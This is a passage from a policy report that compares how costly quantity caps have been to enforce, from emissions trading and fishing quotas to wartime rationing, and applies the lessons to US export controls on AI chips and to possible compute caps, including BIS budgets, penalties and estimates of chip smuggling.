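A plant without enough allowances automatically owes a fine for each ton of the shortfall. Congress set the fine at $2,000 in 1990 and tied it to inflation. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) gives about $5,053 for 2025. The plant also loses allowances equal to the shortfall the following year, so it can't simply pay the fine to pollute more. Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2015), the agency also keeps its other enforcement powers.

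From 1995 to 2007, EPA fined 23 units for excess emissions, fewer than one for every 1,000 yearly checks, and collected $3.4 million. All the fines were for the years 2000 to 2004. In 2000, the program grew from 398 units to 2,262 and its cap tightened. By 2005, violations had returned to zero, even though the program covered about 3,500 units. A sudden expansion therefore doesn't have to raise the violation rate permanently.

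The government's costs were low partly because owners paid for the measuring. The instruments cost an average of about $124,000 a year per unit. If 36% of the units in the program in 2007 had them, the total was about $158 million a year.

Plants also had less reason to cheat than Congress might have expected, because they could comply cheaply. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the program's cost-effectiveness to the earlier deregulation of railways, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from western states.

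### Similar rules in Los Angeles

In 1994, Los Angeles started the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), a cap-and-trade program for smog-forming gases. It covered about 330 sites and borrowed many of its monitoring rules from the Acid Rain Program. Yet the local agency later wrote that enforcing it took an "enormous amount of resources".

The sites used so many kinds of equipment that the agency couldn't develop one tool to check emissions at all of them. Only about 15% of pollution sources had continuous instruments. Many of these instruments arrived late or malfunctioned, and in the first few years about a fifth of the emissions data were estimates that replaced missing measurements. Inspectors ended up auditing every site every year, which the designers apparently hadn't planned. An audit could take a team several weeks.

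McAllister counted 949 enforcement actions for violations between 1994 and 2006. About 78% of the sites that ever took part faced at least one. Late or missing reports were the most common reason, closely followed by emissions above a site's allowances. The agency's four or five prosecutors negotiated each penalty rather than applying an automatic fine, and state law required officials to consider factors such as the harm done and the violator's finances. The average case took 30 months from violation to resolution. More than half of the settlements were for less than $5,000, though one power company paid $17 million.

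Violations peaked when allowances were scarcest. During California's electricity crisis in 2000, power stations ran more, allowance prices rose sharply and total emissions exceeded the cap. Fifty sites exceeded their allowances that year, compared with 10 in 1997 and 20 in 2006. The agency's overall caseload didn't fall back as far, with 71 to 89 actions for each year from 2002 to 2006, compared with 44 to 64 from 1995 to 1998.

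McAllister thinks, probably rightly, that Los Angeles found more violations than the Acid Rain Program partly because its officials looked harder. They audited every site in detail, while EPA relied heavily on electronic checks. An automated system could similarly give data centres an excellent compliance record because its sensors can't detect some ways of cheating.

### Europe's falling cap

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and now covers more than 12,000 power plants, factories, airlines and shipping companies. Together they produce about 40% of the EU's emissions. According to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the number of allowances for power, industry and shipping falls from 1.39 billion in 2024 to 1.19 billion in 2026.

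Europe relies much less than the United States did on instruments that measure emissions continuously, and only 3.2% of fixed sites use them. Most sites calculate their emissions, typically from the fuel they burn. An accredited private verifier checks the annual report, and then a public authority checks it. In 2024, officials in 18 countries also inspected sites in person. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered, and still has to supply the missing allowances.

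Operators responsible for over 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in 2024. Authorities fined 31 fixed sites for surrendering too few allowances. Penalties for emissions violations at fixed sites came to €476.5 million, so some of the few violators were very large.

The fixed fine becomes a weaker deterrent as the carbon price rises. At €75 a tonne, the deterrence formula requires a 43% chance of detection to make hiding a tonne unprofitable, and at €150 it requires 60%. If an operator reports its emissions honestly, the authorities will certainly notice a shortfall, because they only have to compare the report with the allowances surrendered, but they are much less certain to notice a false report. China's national carbon market has a similar weakness, and ICAP's *Compare ETS* notes that a 2024 regulation significantly increased the market's penalties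 for data fraud.

Europe's worst early failures were tax fraud and theft involving allowances, rather than problems with emissions. Around 2008 and 2009, criminals bought allowances free of value-added tax in one country, sold them with the tax added in another, and disappeared without handing over the tax. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the lost tax at about €5 billion. In January 2011, thieves broke into accounts in national registries and stole allowances worth tens of millions of euros, so the Commission temporarily suspended most transfers. Governments changed their tax rules, and the EU moved the accounts into a central registry with tighter security.

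A regulator that makes permits tradable also has to protect them from theft, and firms still bear part of the cost. Panteia's *Onderzoek regeldruk Europese emissiehandelssysteem* (2025), a study for the Dutch climate ministry, reports complaints that firms may need notarised documents to update basic account details.

### Whether stricter caps cost more to run

The evidence on whether administration became more expensive as Europe's cap fell is incomplete, because surveys from different years and countries measured different things. *Assessment of costs to UK participants of compliance with Phase III* (Talbot, 2016) covers 2013 to 2020 and leaves out the price of allowances and the cost of cutting pollution. An average site in the main scheme spent £33,700 in the first year, including £13,200 on one-time tasks such as registration, and about £20,600 a year after that. Another survey for the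 UK government found about £16,400 per site, but the two surveys may not have counted the same costs, so the difference isn't good evidence of an increase.

Larger sites spent far less per tonne on compliance. Sites emitting more than 500,000 tonnes spent about £0.03 per tonne, while those in the main scheme emitting less than 25,000 tonnes spent £2.83, over 90 times as much. Within a site, the smallest sources produced less than 2% of emissions but accounted for half the average cost of monitoring and reporting. European governments can exempt small emitters from the main system, and Talbot's results suggest that this lowered costs for the British sites that opted out. France, Germany and Spain all used the exemption in 2024, according to Panteia. Under a loose cap, compute regulators could make similar savings by exempting small sites, but a strict cap might have to cover them although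 they are the most expensive to supervise.

In the Netherlands, Panteia estimated that 326 fixed sites spent about €21 million on administration in 2024, or €64,000 each. The heaviest tasks were measuring emissions, paying for verification and applying for free allowances. Firms complained about frequent changes to the rules, including new duties for those receiving free allowances. A lower cap doesn't by itself add to this work, because a factory measures its emissions the same way whether governments issue 1.4 billion allowances or 1.2 billion.

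Deciding who gets free allowances can create much more work for officials. Carbon Pulse's *EU ETS administrative costs could soar after 2020* (2016) reported a forecast by the consultancy Ecofys that new methods for calculating free allocations could bring administrative costs to €173 million over the following decade. That was more than double what the Commission expected, and public authorities would bear about three-quarters of the cost. A compute quota that took account of each developer's needs or past use would require similar calculations.

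The EU's second trading system, for buildings and road transport, also shows how a government can extend a cap to millions of people without giving officials more work. Fuel suppliers must report emissions and surrender allowances, so nobody has to inspect cars or household boilers. A government could similarly regulate chip factories to enforce a limit on chip holdings, but not to enforce a limit on training.

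A strict cap may meet political resistance before it causes widespread cheating. In its *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive 2003/87/EC and Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2026), the European Commission responded to high energy prices and worries about competitiveness by seeking "a more gradual decarbonisation pathway" and less paperwork. If firms can persuade a government to loosen a limit, compliance can stay high and enforcement costs can stay low while the limit achieves less.

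### Who pays to count fish

Fisheries managers usually set a total catch for each species and divide it into quotas. Iceland lets fishing companies trade their quotas and requires them to weigh their fish at approved ports. Companies that exceed their quotas can be fined or lose their permits. Weighing is fairly cheap because boats have to come back to land, but it misses any fish that crews throw overboard. Crews may do this because they have no quota for a species or want to save their quota for larger, more valuable fish. Compliance rates based on landings are therefore too high by an unknown amount. When New Zealand began putting cameras on inshore boats, crews reported far more discarded fish.

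Arnason, Hannesson and Schrank (2000), in *Costs of Fisheries Management*, found that governments spent about 3% of the value of the catch on managing fisheries in Iceland, 10% in Norway and 15% to 25% in Newfoundland. These figures include scientific research and administration, so enforcement alone costs less. Newfoundland's higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean its rules were that much harder to enforce, because its cod stocks collapsed and Canada closed the main cod fishery in 1992, which reduced the value of the catch while the government still had scientists and patrols to pay for. Mangin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Fishery Management Upgrades Worth the Cost?*, found that the benefits of better management would generally exceed the extra cost.

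These percentages give a rough guide to what supervising compute might cost. At $31,250 each, the 16 million H100-equivalents thought to be in operation at the end of 2025 would cost $500 billion, or $125 billion a year if they last four years. Supervision would cost $3.75 billion a year at 3% of that annual figure and $12.5 billion at 10%. Permanent inspectors at every data centre above 10 megawatts would cost up to $2.65 billion by the earlier estimate, or 2.1%, which is a smaller share than Iceland spends on its fisheries. Covering every data centre above 0.1 megawatts would cost $20 billion to $60 billion, or 16% to 48%.

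People in fishing have also argued bitterly over who pays for enforcement. US law lets the government require boats to carry observers and makes certain fleets pay for them, generally with fees of no more than 2% or 3% of the catch's value. In 2020, the fisheries service decided that Atlantic herring boats would also have to pay for monitors on some trips, although the law didn't name them. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could reduce a boat owner's annual returns by up to 20%. The service suspended the programme in 2023 because it couldn't fund its own share of the costs.

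Boat owners took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in their favour in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The court held that judges shouldn't defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the government could charge the owners. The ruling weakened the legal position of federal regulators in general. A compute law that doesn't state who pays for inspectors could lead to a similar lawsuit from much richer opponents.

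### Rationing in the United States, 1942 to 1946

During the Second World War, the US Office of Price Administration limited prices and rationed goods such as tyres, sugar, petrol and meat. Congress gave the agency the power to enforce price ceilings in January 1942, and that spring it froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged in March.

Under wartime rationing, households received coupon books and handed over coupons when they bought many of the rationed foods. Shops needed those coupons to restock from wholesalers, who also had to account for them. Officials could therefore compare the flow of goods and coupons without watching every sale. A chip registry would work much the same way if every reseller had to account for its stock.

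Prices were harder to check at first. Under the March freeze, two shops on the same street could have different legal prices for the same tin of beans, so a customer couldn't easily recognise an overcharge. The agency later set fixed ceilings in dollars and cents for many foods, and shoppers and volunteers could check a shop's prices against a posted list. Customers who paid too much could sue for three times the overcharge. The government could also seek court orders, stop a shop from selling rationed goods, or prosecute.

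Even with this help, the agency had over 60,000 paid staff at its height. Volunteers on about 5,500 local boards did much of the daily work. Officials took action against tens of thousands of sellers, mostly without a criminal trial.

*Drastic Measures* (Rockoff 1984), a history of American wage and price controls, describes how sellers got around the rules. Some sold goods above the legal ceiling. Others kept to the legal price but reduced quality, or stopped making their cheapest products so that customers had to buy expensive ones. Criminals stole and forged petrol coupons. Meat was especially hard to control because farmers could sell animals to many small slaughterhouses. Nobody can calculate an overall compliance rate, because a reduction in quality, such as thinner cloth in a shirt, might never be recorded as a violation.

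The controls still held down recorded prices. The official consumer price index rose by about 7% between April 1943 and June 1946, then by about 6% in July 1946 alone, when the controls lapsed for most of the month. Some of that jump was earlier inflation that the index had missed because it didn't fully count illegal prices or declining quality.

Public support made rationing easier to enforce during the war. Opinion polls regularly found majorities in favour of controls, and volunteers did work that the government would otherwise have had to hire people to do. Support weakened after victory, especially when meat disappeared from shops in 1946 because farmers held back their animals in the hope of higher prices. President Truman ended controls on meat that October and most others in November. Rationing is therefore evidence of what an emergency agency can do for about four years with patriotic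 support. It provides little evidence about a compute cap that has to last for decades, particularly if the public never sees the disaster the cap is meant to prevent.

### What seems to drive the cost

Five cases that differ in several ways at once are too few to show how much each feature adds to the cost of enforcement. Even RECLAIM and the Acid Rain Program, which had similar monitoring rules, differed in their mix of sites, their fines and how thorough their inspections were. The five are also famous cases rather than a random sample of quotas.

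| Limit | Who had to obey | How officials measured use | Temptation to cheat | Burden over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program | About 3,500 similar generating units | Mostly automatic instruments | Low, because cleaner coal was cheap | Fines followed the expansion of 2000 and had stopped by 2005 |
| RECLAIM | About 330 varied sites | Some automatic instruments, plus yearly audits | High during the crisis of 2000 | Caseload stayed above its early level |
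| EU emissions trading | Over 12,000 sites and companies | Calculations that private verifiers check | Rises with the carbon price | High compliance, but new duties added paperwork |
| Fishing quotas | Many boats at sea | Weighing in port, observers and cameras | High when fish are valuable or quota is short | Cost as a share of the catch rises if stocks collapse |
| US wartime controls | Most shops and households | Coupons, business records and complaints | High for meat and petrol | Large staff by the end of the war, then loss of public support |

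The variety of sites seems to matter more than their number, because inspectors can't reuse the same method everywhere. Los Angeles struggled with 330 sites, while the European system covers more than 12,000 and has very high compliance. Large AI data centres have fairly similar equipment, and their operators already record how customers use it, so they resemble American power plants more than the mixture of sites in Los Angeles. Their number is also manageable, since the Acid Rain Program covered 1,248 facilities in 2009, close to the upper estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts. If a lower cap brought in university clusters, hospitals and small offices, supervisors would have to check more sites, and those sites would vary much more.

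Automatic measurement is cheap for a government if owners pay for it, but small owners may not be able to afford it. Sixteen H100s cost about $125,000 a year over a four-year life. A monitor that cost as much as those on American smokestacks would double that. The same monitor would add about 0.2% to the cost of 10,000 H100s. Small owners would probably resist as strongly as the herring fishermen did, or move their work to a large cloud company that already had monitors.

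Smokestack instruments also measure exactly what the law limits. A power meter at a data centre measures only electricity, so inspectors have to infer whether the chips are training a forbidden model. Fishing quotas may be a better comparison, because officials can weigh the catch accurately in port but still don't know what happened at sea.

Trading reduces the temptation to cheat, because a firm that runs short can buy allowances instead of breaking the law. It doesn't help when the whole market runs short, as happened in Los Angeles in 2000. If each training run has a fixed cap, a developer can't legally exceed it at any price, so one that would gain a lot from a larger run could have a much stronger incentive to cheat than a firm in a carbon market. Tradable permits for compute could reduce that incentive if the aim was to limit total use, but they would be unsuitable if any run above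 the cap was too dangerous to allow.

High compliance would also be less reassuring under a compute cap than under an emissions cap, where a violator can make up for excess pollution the following year. If the owners of 99% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents obeyed a compute cap, the remaining owners would still have 160,000. Running together at half their rated 8-bit speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about ten weeks.

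## US controls on AI chip exports, 2022 to 2026

The American system of export controls on AI chips is the largest limit on compute now in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which exports need a licence, grants or refuses licences, and investigates violations. When the system began in October 2022, officials mostly had to check shipments to China. By November 2026, they also had to know who was renting computing time in data centres around the world, and BIS had asked Congress to nearly double its budget.

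### How the rules spread along the supply chain

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In January 2023, the bureau extended the restrictions to Macau because buyers there might pass the goods on to mainland China.

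The 2022 rule covered only chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which US rules didn't restrict until October 2023 (The Republic of Agora, 2025). Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about four times their proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. More inspectors couldn't have prevented the training run, because the chips were legal to sell.

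BIS closed that gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covered more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes a companion rule that added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all, to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, also needed a licence to send chips to the 13.

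The October 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign offices. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Three years later, BIS and the industry disagreed about what those words covered.

China could also try to make its own chips. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). BIS said it aimed to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). A month later, it added checks for foundries and for the companies that package finished chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures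 for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). These checks make it harder for a restricted Chinese designer to have its chips made abroad.

Each change gave BIS another group of companies to supervise. It began with chip sellers and their Chinese customers, and within 27 months it was also dealing with memory makers, foundries and packaging companies. Most of the extra work came from the ways around each earlier rule, and little of it came from growth in the number of chips.

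### Rules that BIS suspended or relaxed

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide, with allowances for many countries, and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers that store what a model has learned). In May 2025, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule.

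That decision gave companies reason to wonder whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also stopped enforcing the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a different section of the regulations, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. In guidance of 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement, BIS (2026) stated that the requirement had remained in force throughout. Data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice.

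On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which was meant to stop listed companies from buying through related firms. By 10 November, it had also suspended this rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Exporters therefore had to prepare for a rule that was in force for only six weeks. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a further extension of the suspension.

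The biggest relaxation came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The sale must not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers, the buyer must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance. At a congressional hearing in July, officials confirmed for the first time that H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1.

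Legal sales should make smuggling H200s less profitable, because buyers who can get a licence no longer have to pay a smuggler's price. BIS can then deter smuggling with a lower chance of detecting it. But this saving requires giving up some of the protection, and BIS has to review licences and check that buyers keep to their conditions. Buyers who want newer chips have as much reason to smuggle as before. President Trump defended the policy in November, calling sales of less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

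### Controlling computing power that customers rent

In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Checking the chips' locations would not have revealed such rentals.

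BIS published an interim final rule on this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries with computing power of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

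A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 757 H100s about 15 days at half their stated 8-bit speed, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about five months. The limit makes very large rented runs difficult but still allows runs that a strict cap would forbid. If training efficiency triples every year, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 253 H100s after one year and 84 after two to keep it equally strict.

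According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS counts connected data centres together if they operate as a single pool, so companies can't avoid the limit by splitting work between them. But the rule covers only exports, so it leaves out data centres inside the United States. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and viewers, if the companies file a report.

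BIS has passed much of the checking to sellers. A chip supplier should obtain the foreign data centre's records of its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Investigators no longer have to start by proving what the supplier knew, which should make each case cheaper for the government. Sellers and data centres bear more of the cost, and law-abiding customers have to reveal who owns them.

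The work also lasts longer than it did under the earlier rules, where the main check came before shipment. A data centre that takes on a new Chinese customer years after its chips arrive would need BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If chips stay in use for four years, somebody has to track the customers for that long, and every new shipment adds to the number of chips under supervision.

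The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on. American companies there don't need the licence, but their suppliers must file monthly reports listing the parties, product and quantity. The rule also tightens limits on chip factories. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for advanced chip designers in Israel, who can't qualify as "authorized" and need separate approval.

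Some of the cost may also fall on other governments. Commerce will look for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or adding organisations to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such records would help BIS more than a few extra visits by its own officers, if Malaysian officials check them.

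The most disputed part of the rule is BIS's current position that "for an entity", in the 2023 rule, always included chips in data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS tells companies that violated this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. If exporters had misunderstood the 2023 rule, punishing them would raise the problem Stigler described with fining the innocent.

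Nvidia had apparently adopted a similar test just before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. A data centre that met that condition could still exceed the new limit, since a site with 10,000 H100s could use 49% of them, or 4,900 chips, to serve Chinese customers.

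### What BIS spends

Officials give different totals for BIS's funding and penalties, partly because some totals cover the whole bureau and others only its enforcement arm. The table uses fiscal years, which start on 1 October of the previous year, though Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's penalty totals may follow another calendar. A dash means that the officials' statements and budget accounts used here contain no figure.

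| Year | Whole bureau | Enforcement | Staff | Officers abroad | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | $16 million |
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million | – | – | $278 million with forfeitures and restitution, or $324 million by Kessler's count |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | – | 11 or 25 | Over $258 million in civil penalties by mid-April |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $255 million or $301 million | 1,077 positions in the bureau, including 370 new ones in enforcement | Over 65 | – |

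David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that his unit had $87 million in funding in 2025. He said it brought in $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution that year, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* gives the same total, $278 million, but lists funding of $191 million, which must be for the whole bureau.

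Kessler gave a higher penalty total than Peters in his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He put penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and said that administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled from the year before, according to Mondaq. If the $324 million were all administrative penalties, doubling it would mean that BIS had collected about $650 million by July, but the large settlements he listed for 2026 total less than half of that. His total may be higher than Peters's because he used calendar years or included money that Peters left out.

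Figures for the number of officers abroad also differ. At the February hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 officers overseas checking that buyers were using American goods as promised. Mondaq's account of the budget request in April gives 25, rising to more than 65. Most likely, 25 counts the posts Congress had funded, some of them still vacant, and 11 counts the officers already at work.

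The enforcement request for 2027 is about $255 million according to Mondaq and $301 million according to Kessler. The higher figure probably includes support or analysis that the lower one leaves out. Congress need not grant either amount. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million for the whole bureau, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Congress provided $235 million. That was $44 million more than the year before, about two-fifths of the increase the administration wanted.

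Enforcement spending rose by 40% from 2025 to 2026, and Kessler's request would multiply it by almost 2.5 in a single year. That increase would keep up with one year's growth in the chip capacity added each quarter, as estimated by Epoch AI. The request suggests that the people who run these controls expect the cost of enforcement to rise steeply for now, although it is only one request and part of it would make up for earlier neglect.

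Each new employee at BIS would cost much more than the $200,000 assumed earlier for a data-centre inspector. BIS wants $151.9 million for 290 special agents and about 40 more officers abroad, which comes to $460,000 per person, or $524,000 if the 290 already include the officers. These amounts presumably cover equipment, travel and overseas housing as well as pay. They support the higher estimates in the previous sections, which were based on $500,000 per inspector.

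Even so, BIS is small compared with what it regulates. Its 2026 budget is about 0.2% of what the world's AI chips cost their owners each year, compared with Iceland's 3% for its fisheries, and the same budget covers everything else BIS controls. If officers abroad had to visit a fifth of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts each year, 11 of them would have to make 182 to 545 visits each. Sixty-five would have to make 31 to 92, which is possible only if they do little else. (The totals include American data centres, so the real numbers would be lower.)

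### How many chips get through

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It based the estimate on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

The range is too wide to show whether the controls work. If all the chips were as fast as an H100 and ran together, 140,000 of them could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 12 weeks, while 10,000 would need three years. In practice, the chips probably went to many owners who could not pool them.

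Peters acknowledged at the February hearing that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on," and pointed to indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over the smuggling and unlicensed export of AI chips. By July, BIS was pursuing further criminal cases over alleged attempts to divert servers through third countries. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia B300 chips, which are much faster than the H200, had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

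Prosecutions show that diversion happens but not how common it is. More cases could mean more smuggling or better investigation, and a case can surface years after the shipment. Tracking diversion over time would require repeating the estimate every year by the same method. A single estimate for 2024 can't show whether the larger enforcement budgets since then have affected diversion.

BIS also struggles to check what happens inside China. Members of Congress asked Peters whether Beijing was delaying BIS visits to buyers. He had not seen evidence of long obstruction but agreed that year-long delays would be unreasonable. Licensed H200 sales make these visits more important, because a buyer's security promises offer little assurance if nobody can confirm them.

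### Penalties and what they measure

The highest civil fine for a violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. At $31,250 per H100, the fixed amount is higher only for sales of five chips or fewer. Peters told Congress that these fines don't deter violators and suggested starting at four times the value, or "dramatically higher". He also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. These reports give BIS cases it doesn't have to find itself.

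In the earlier example, deterring a smuggler who gains the chips' full value required a 33% chance of detection, or 20% if the maximum fine was doubled. BIS's actual detection rate seems to have been far below both. If smugglers diverted 140,000 chips in 2024, and BIS had caught a third of them and imposed the maximum fine, the fines would have totaled about $2.9 billion. Even if smugglers diverted only 10,000 chips, the total would have been $208 million. Kessler's total for fines that year, covering every kind of good, was $16 million.

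This comparison is harsh, since investigations take years and smugglers may also go to prison or lose the goods. It still suggests that a higher penalty limit would do little unless BIS also caught more smugglers. Peters also supports extending the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. If the chance of discovering a violation is 7% a year, it is 30% over five years and 52% over ten. A longer time limit could therefore raise the chance of detection without extra visits, though it wouldn't help against smugglers who have closed their companies and spent the money.

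The largest fines involved products other than AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence Design Systems $95 million over chip-design software, and Bosch $36 million over microelectronics and car software. Peters described the Applied Materials fine as the legal maximum. Because the limit is twice the value of the goods, this implies that they were worth about $126 million. A limit of four times their value would have allowed a fine of $504 million.

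A few such cases make up much of the penalty totals. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) puts Cadence's combined settlement with BIS and the Justice Department at $140 million, which is half of the total Peters counted for 2025. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, Applied Materials accounted for about 98% of all civil penalties. Large, established companies are easier to fine than smugglers because they have money and keep records. The totals therefore reflect BIS's success in penalizing these companies more than its success against chip smuggling.

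NYU also notes that the Cadence settlement relied on what the company had reason to know, including a high probability of a violation, as well as what it actually knew. That standard makes a case easier to prove, so some of the rise in penalties may reflect a tougher approach by BIS rather than more violations.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the penalties to argue that more agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He put their value at three to ten times their cost. In 2025, enforcement brought in 3.2 times its budget, or 1.6 times without the Cadence case. The same argument would give Congress a reason to cut the budget once enforcement worked and fines dwindled.

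### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering laws that would make some of these controls harder for a president to reverse. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would extend export controls to computing power that foreign customers use over a network. BIS's November rule has much the same aim under existing law, but BIS can withdraw a rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

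The Chip Security Act would require security features on chips, such as a way to check their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes it, calling the proposed mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible (SIA, 2026). The association has an interest in avoiding the cost, but its doubts about security are reasonable because work on tamper-resistant devices has gone slowly. A simpler location check would still help BIS notice when an exported chip had moved.

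Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China, have Commerce track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Tracking would add to BIS's permanent workload, but allied restrictions could reduce it, because a buyer refused in one country would have fewer other countries to buy from.

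### Too little money or too many ways around

One view is that chips have got past the controls because BIS couldn't afford to enforce them. Kessler told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to provide the full $215 million increase for 2027. The case is strong for smuggling, because an agency with unexamined leads and 11 officers abroad should catch more violators if it hires more people. Prieger and colleagues' work on tobacco suggests the money would have helped more earlier, before the illegal trade grew.

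The other view is that the controls are inherently easy to get around. Chips are small and valuable, buyers are in many countries, and people can use chips remotely from another country. The history of the rules also supports this view. More enforcement agents would not have stopped DeepSeek from buying H800s while they were legal, and exporters thought that rentals were legal too. BIS had to notice these gaps and write new rules, which took a year for the H800 and, according to the common industry reading of the rules, three years for rentals.

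On either view, political decisions account for some of the leaks, and a bigger enforcement budget doesn't help when officials decide not to act on what they know. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, although BIS issued it.

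Lack of money better explains why BIS left leads unexamined and rarely made visits abroad, and Congress could correct it within a few years. It does little to explain why the rules kept widening, which would probably have happened however much BIS spent. Even a well-funded bureau would have had to extend its checks from shipments to factories and then to customers, and each extension would have needed more staff or more work from the companies under the rules.

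BIS relies heavily on those companies while giving them less help. Government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Mondaq found nothing in the budget request about reducing the licence backlog or improving guidance, although Kessler did ask for engineers to strengthen licence reviews. Chayes and Chayes would expect this to produce more accidental violations, particularly under a 132-page rule that applies to companies in dozens of countries. Clearer guidance costs little compared with 290 agents, and fewer honest mistakes would leave investigators more time to pursue smugglers.

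## Schemes that reallocate compute

Most export controls aim to keep chips away from particular buyers, which Sastry and colleagues call "negative redistribution". Governments can also steer compute towards people who would otherwise have too little. Officials have to check different things depending on the method. Under a quota, they have to know how much compute each holder has, including chips that change hands later. Under a priority rule, they have to check which orders sellers fill first, and under a subsidy, they have to check only the recipients.

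### Rationing chips among countries

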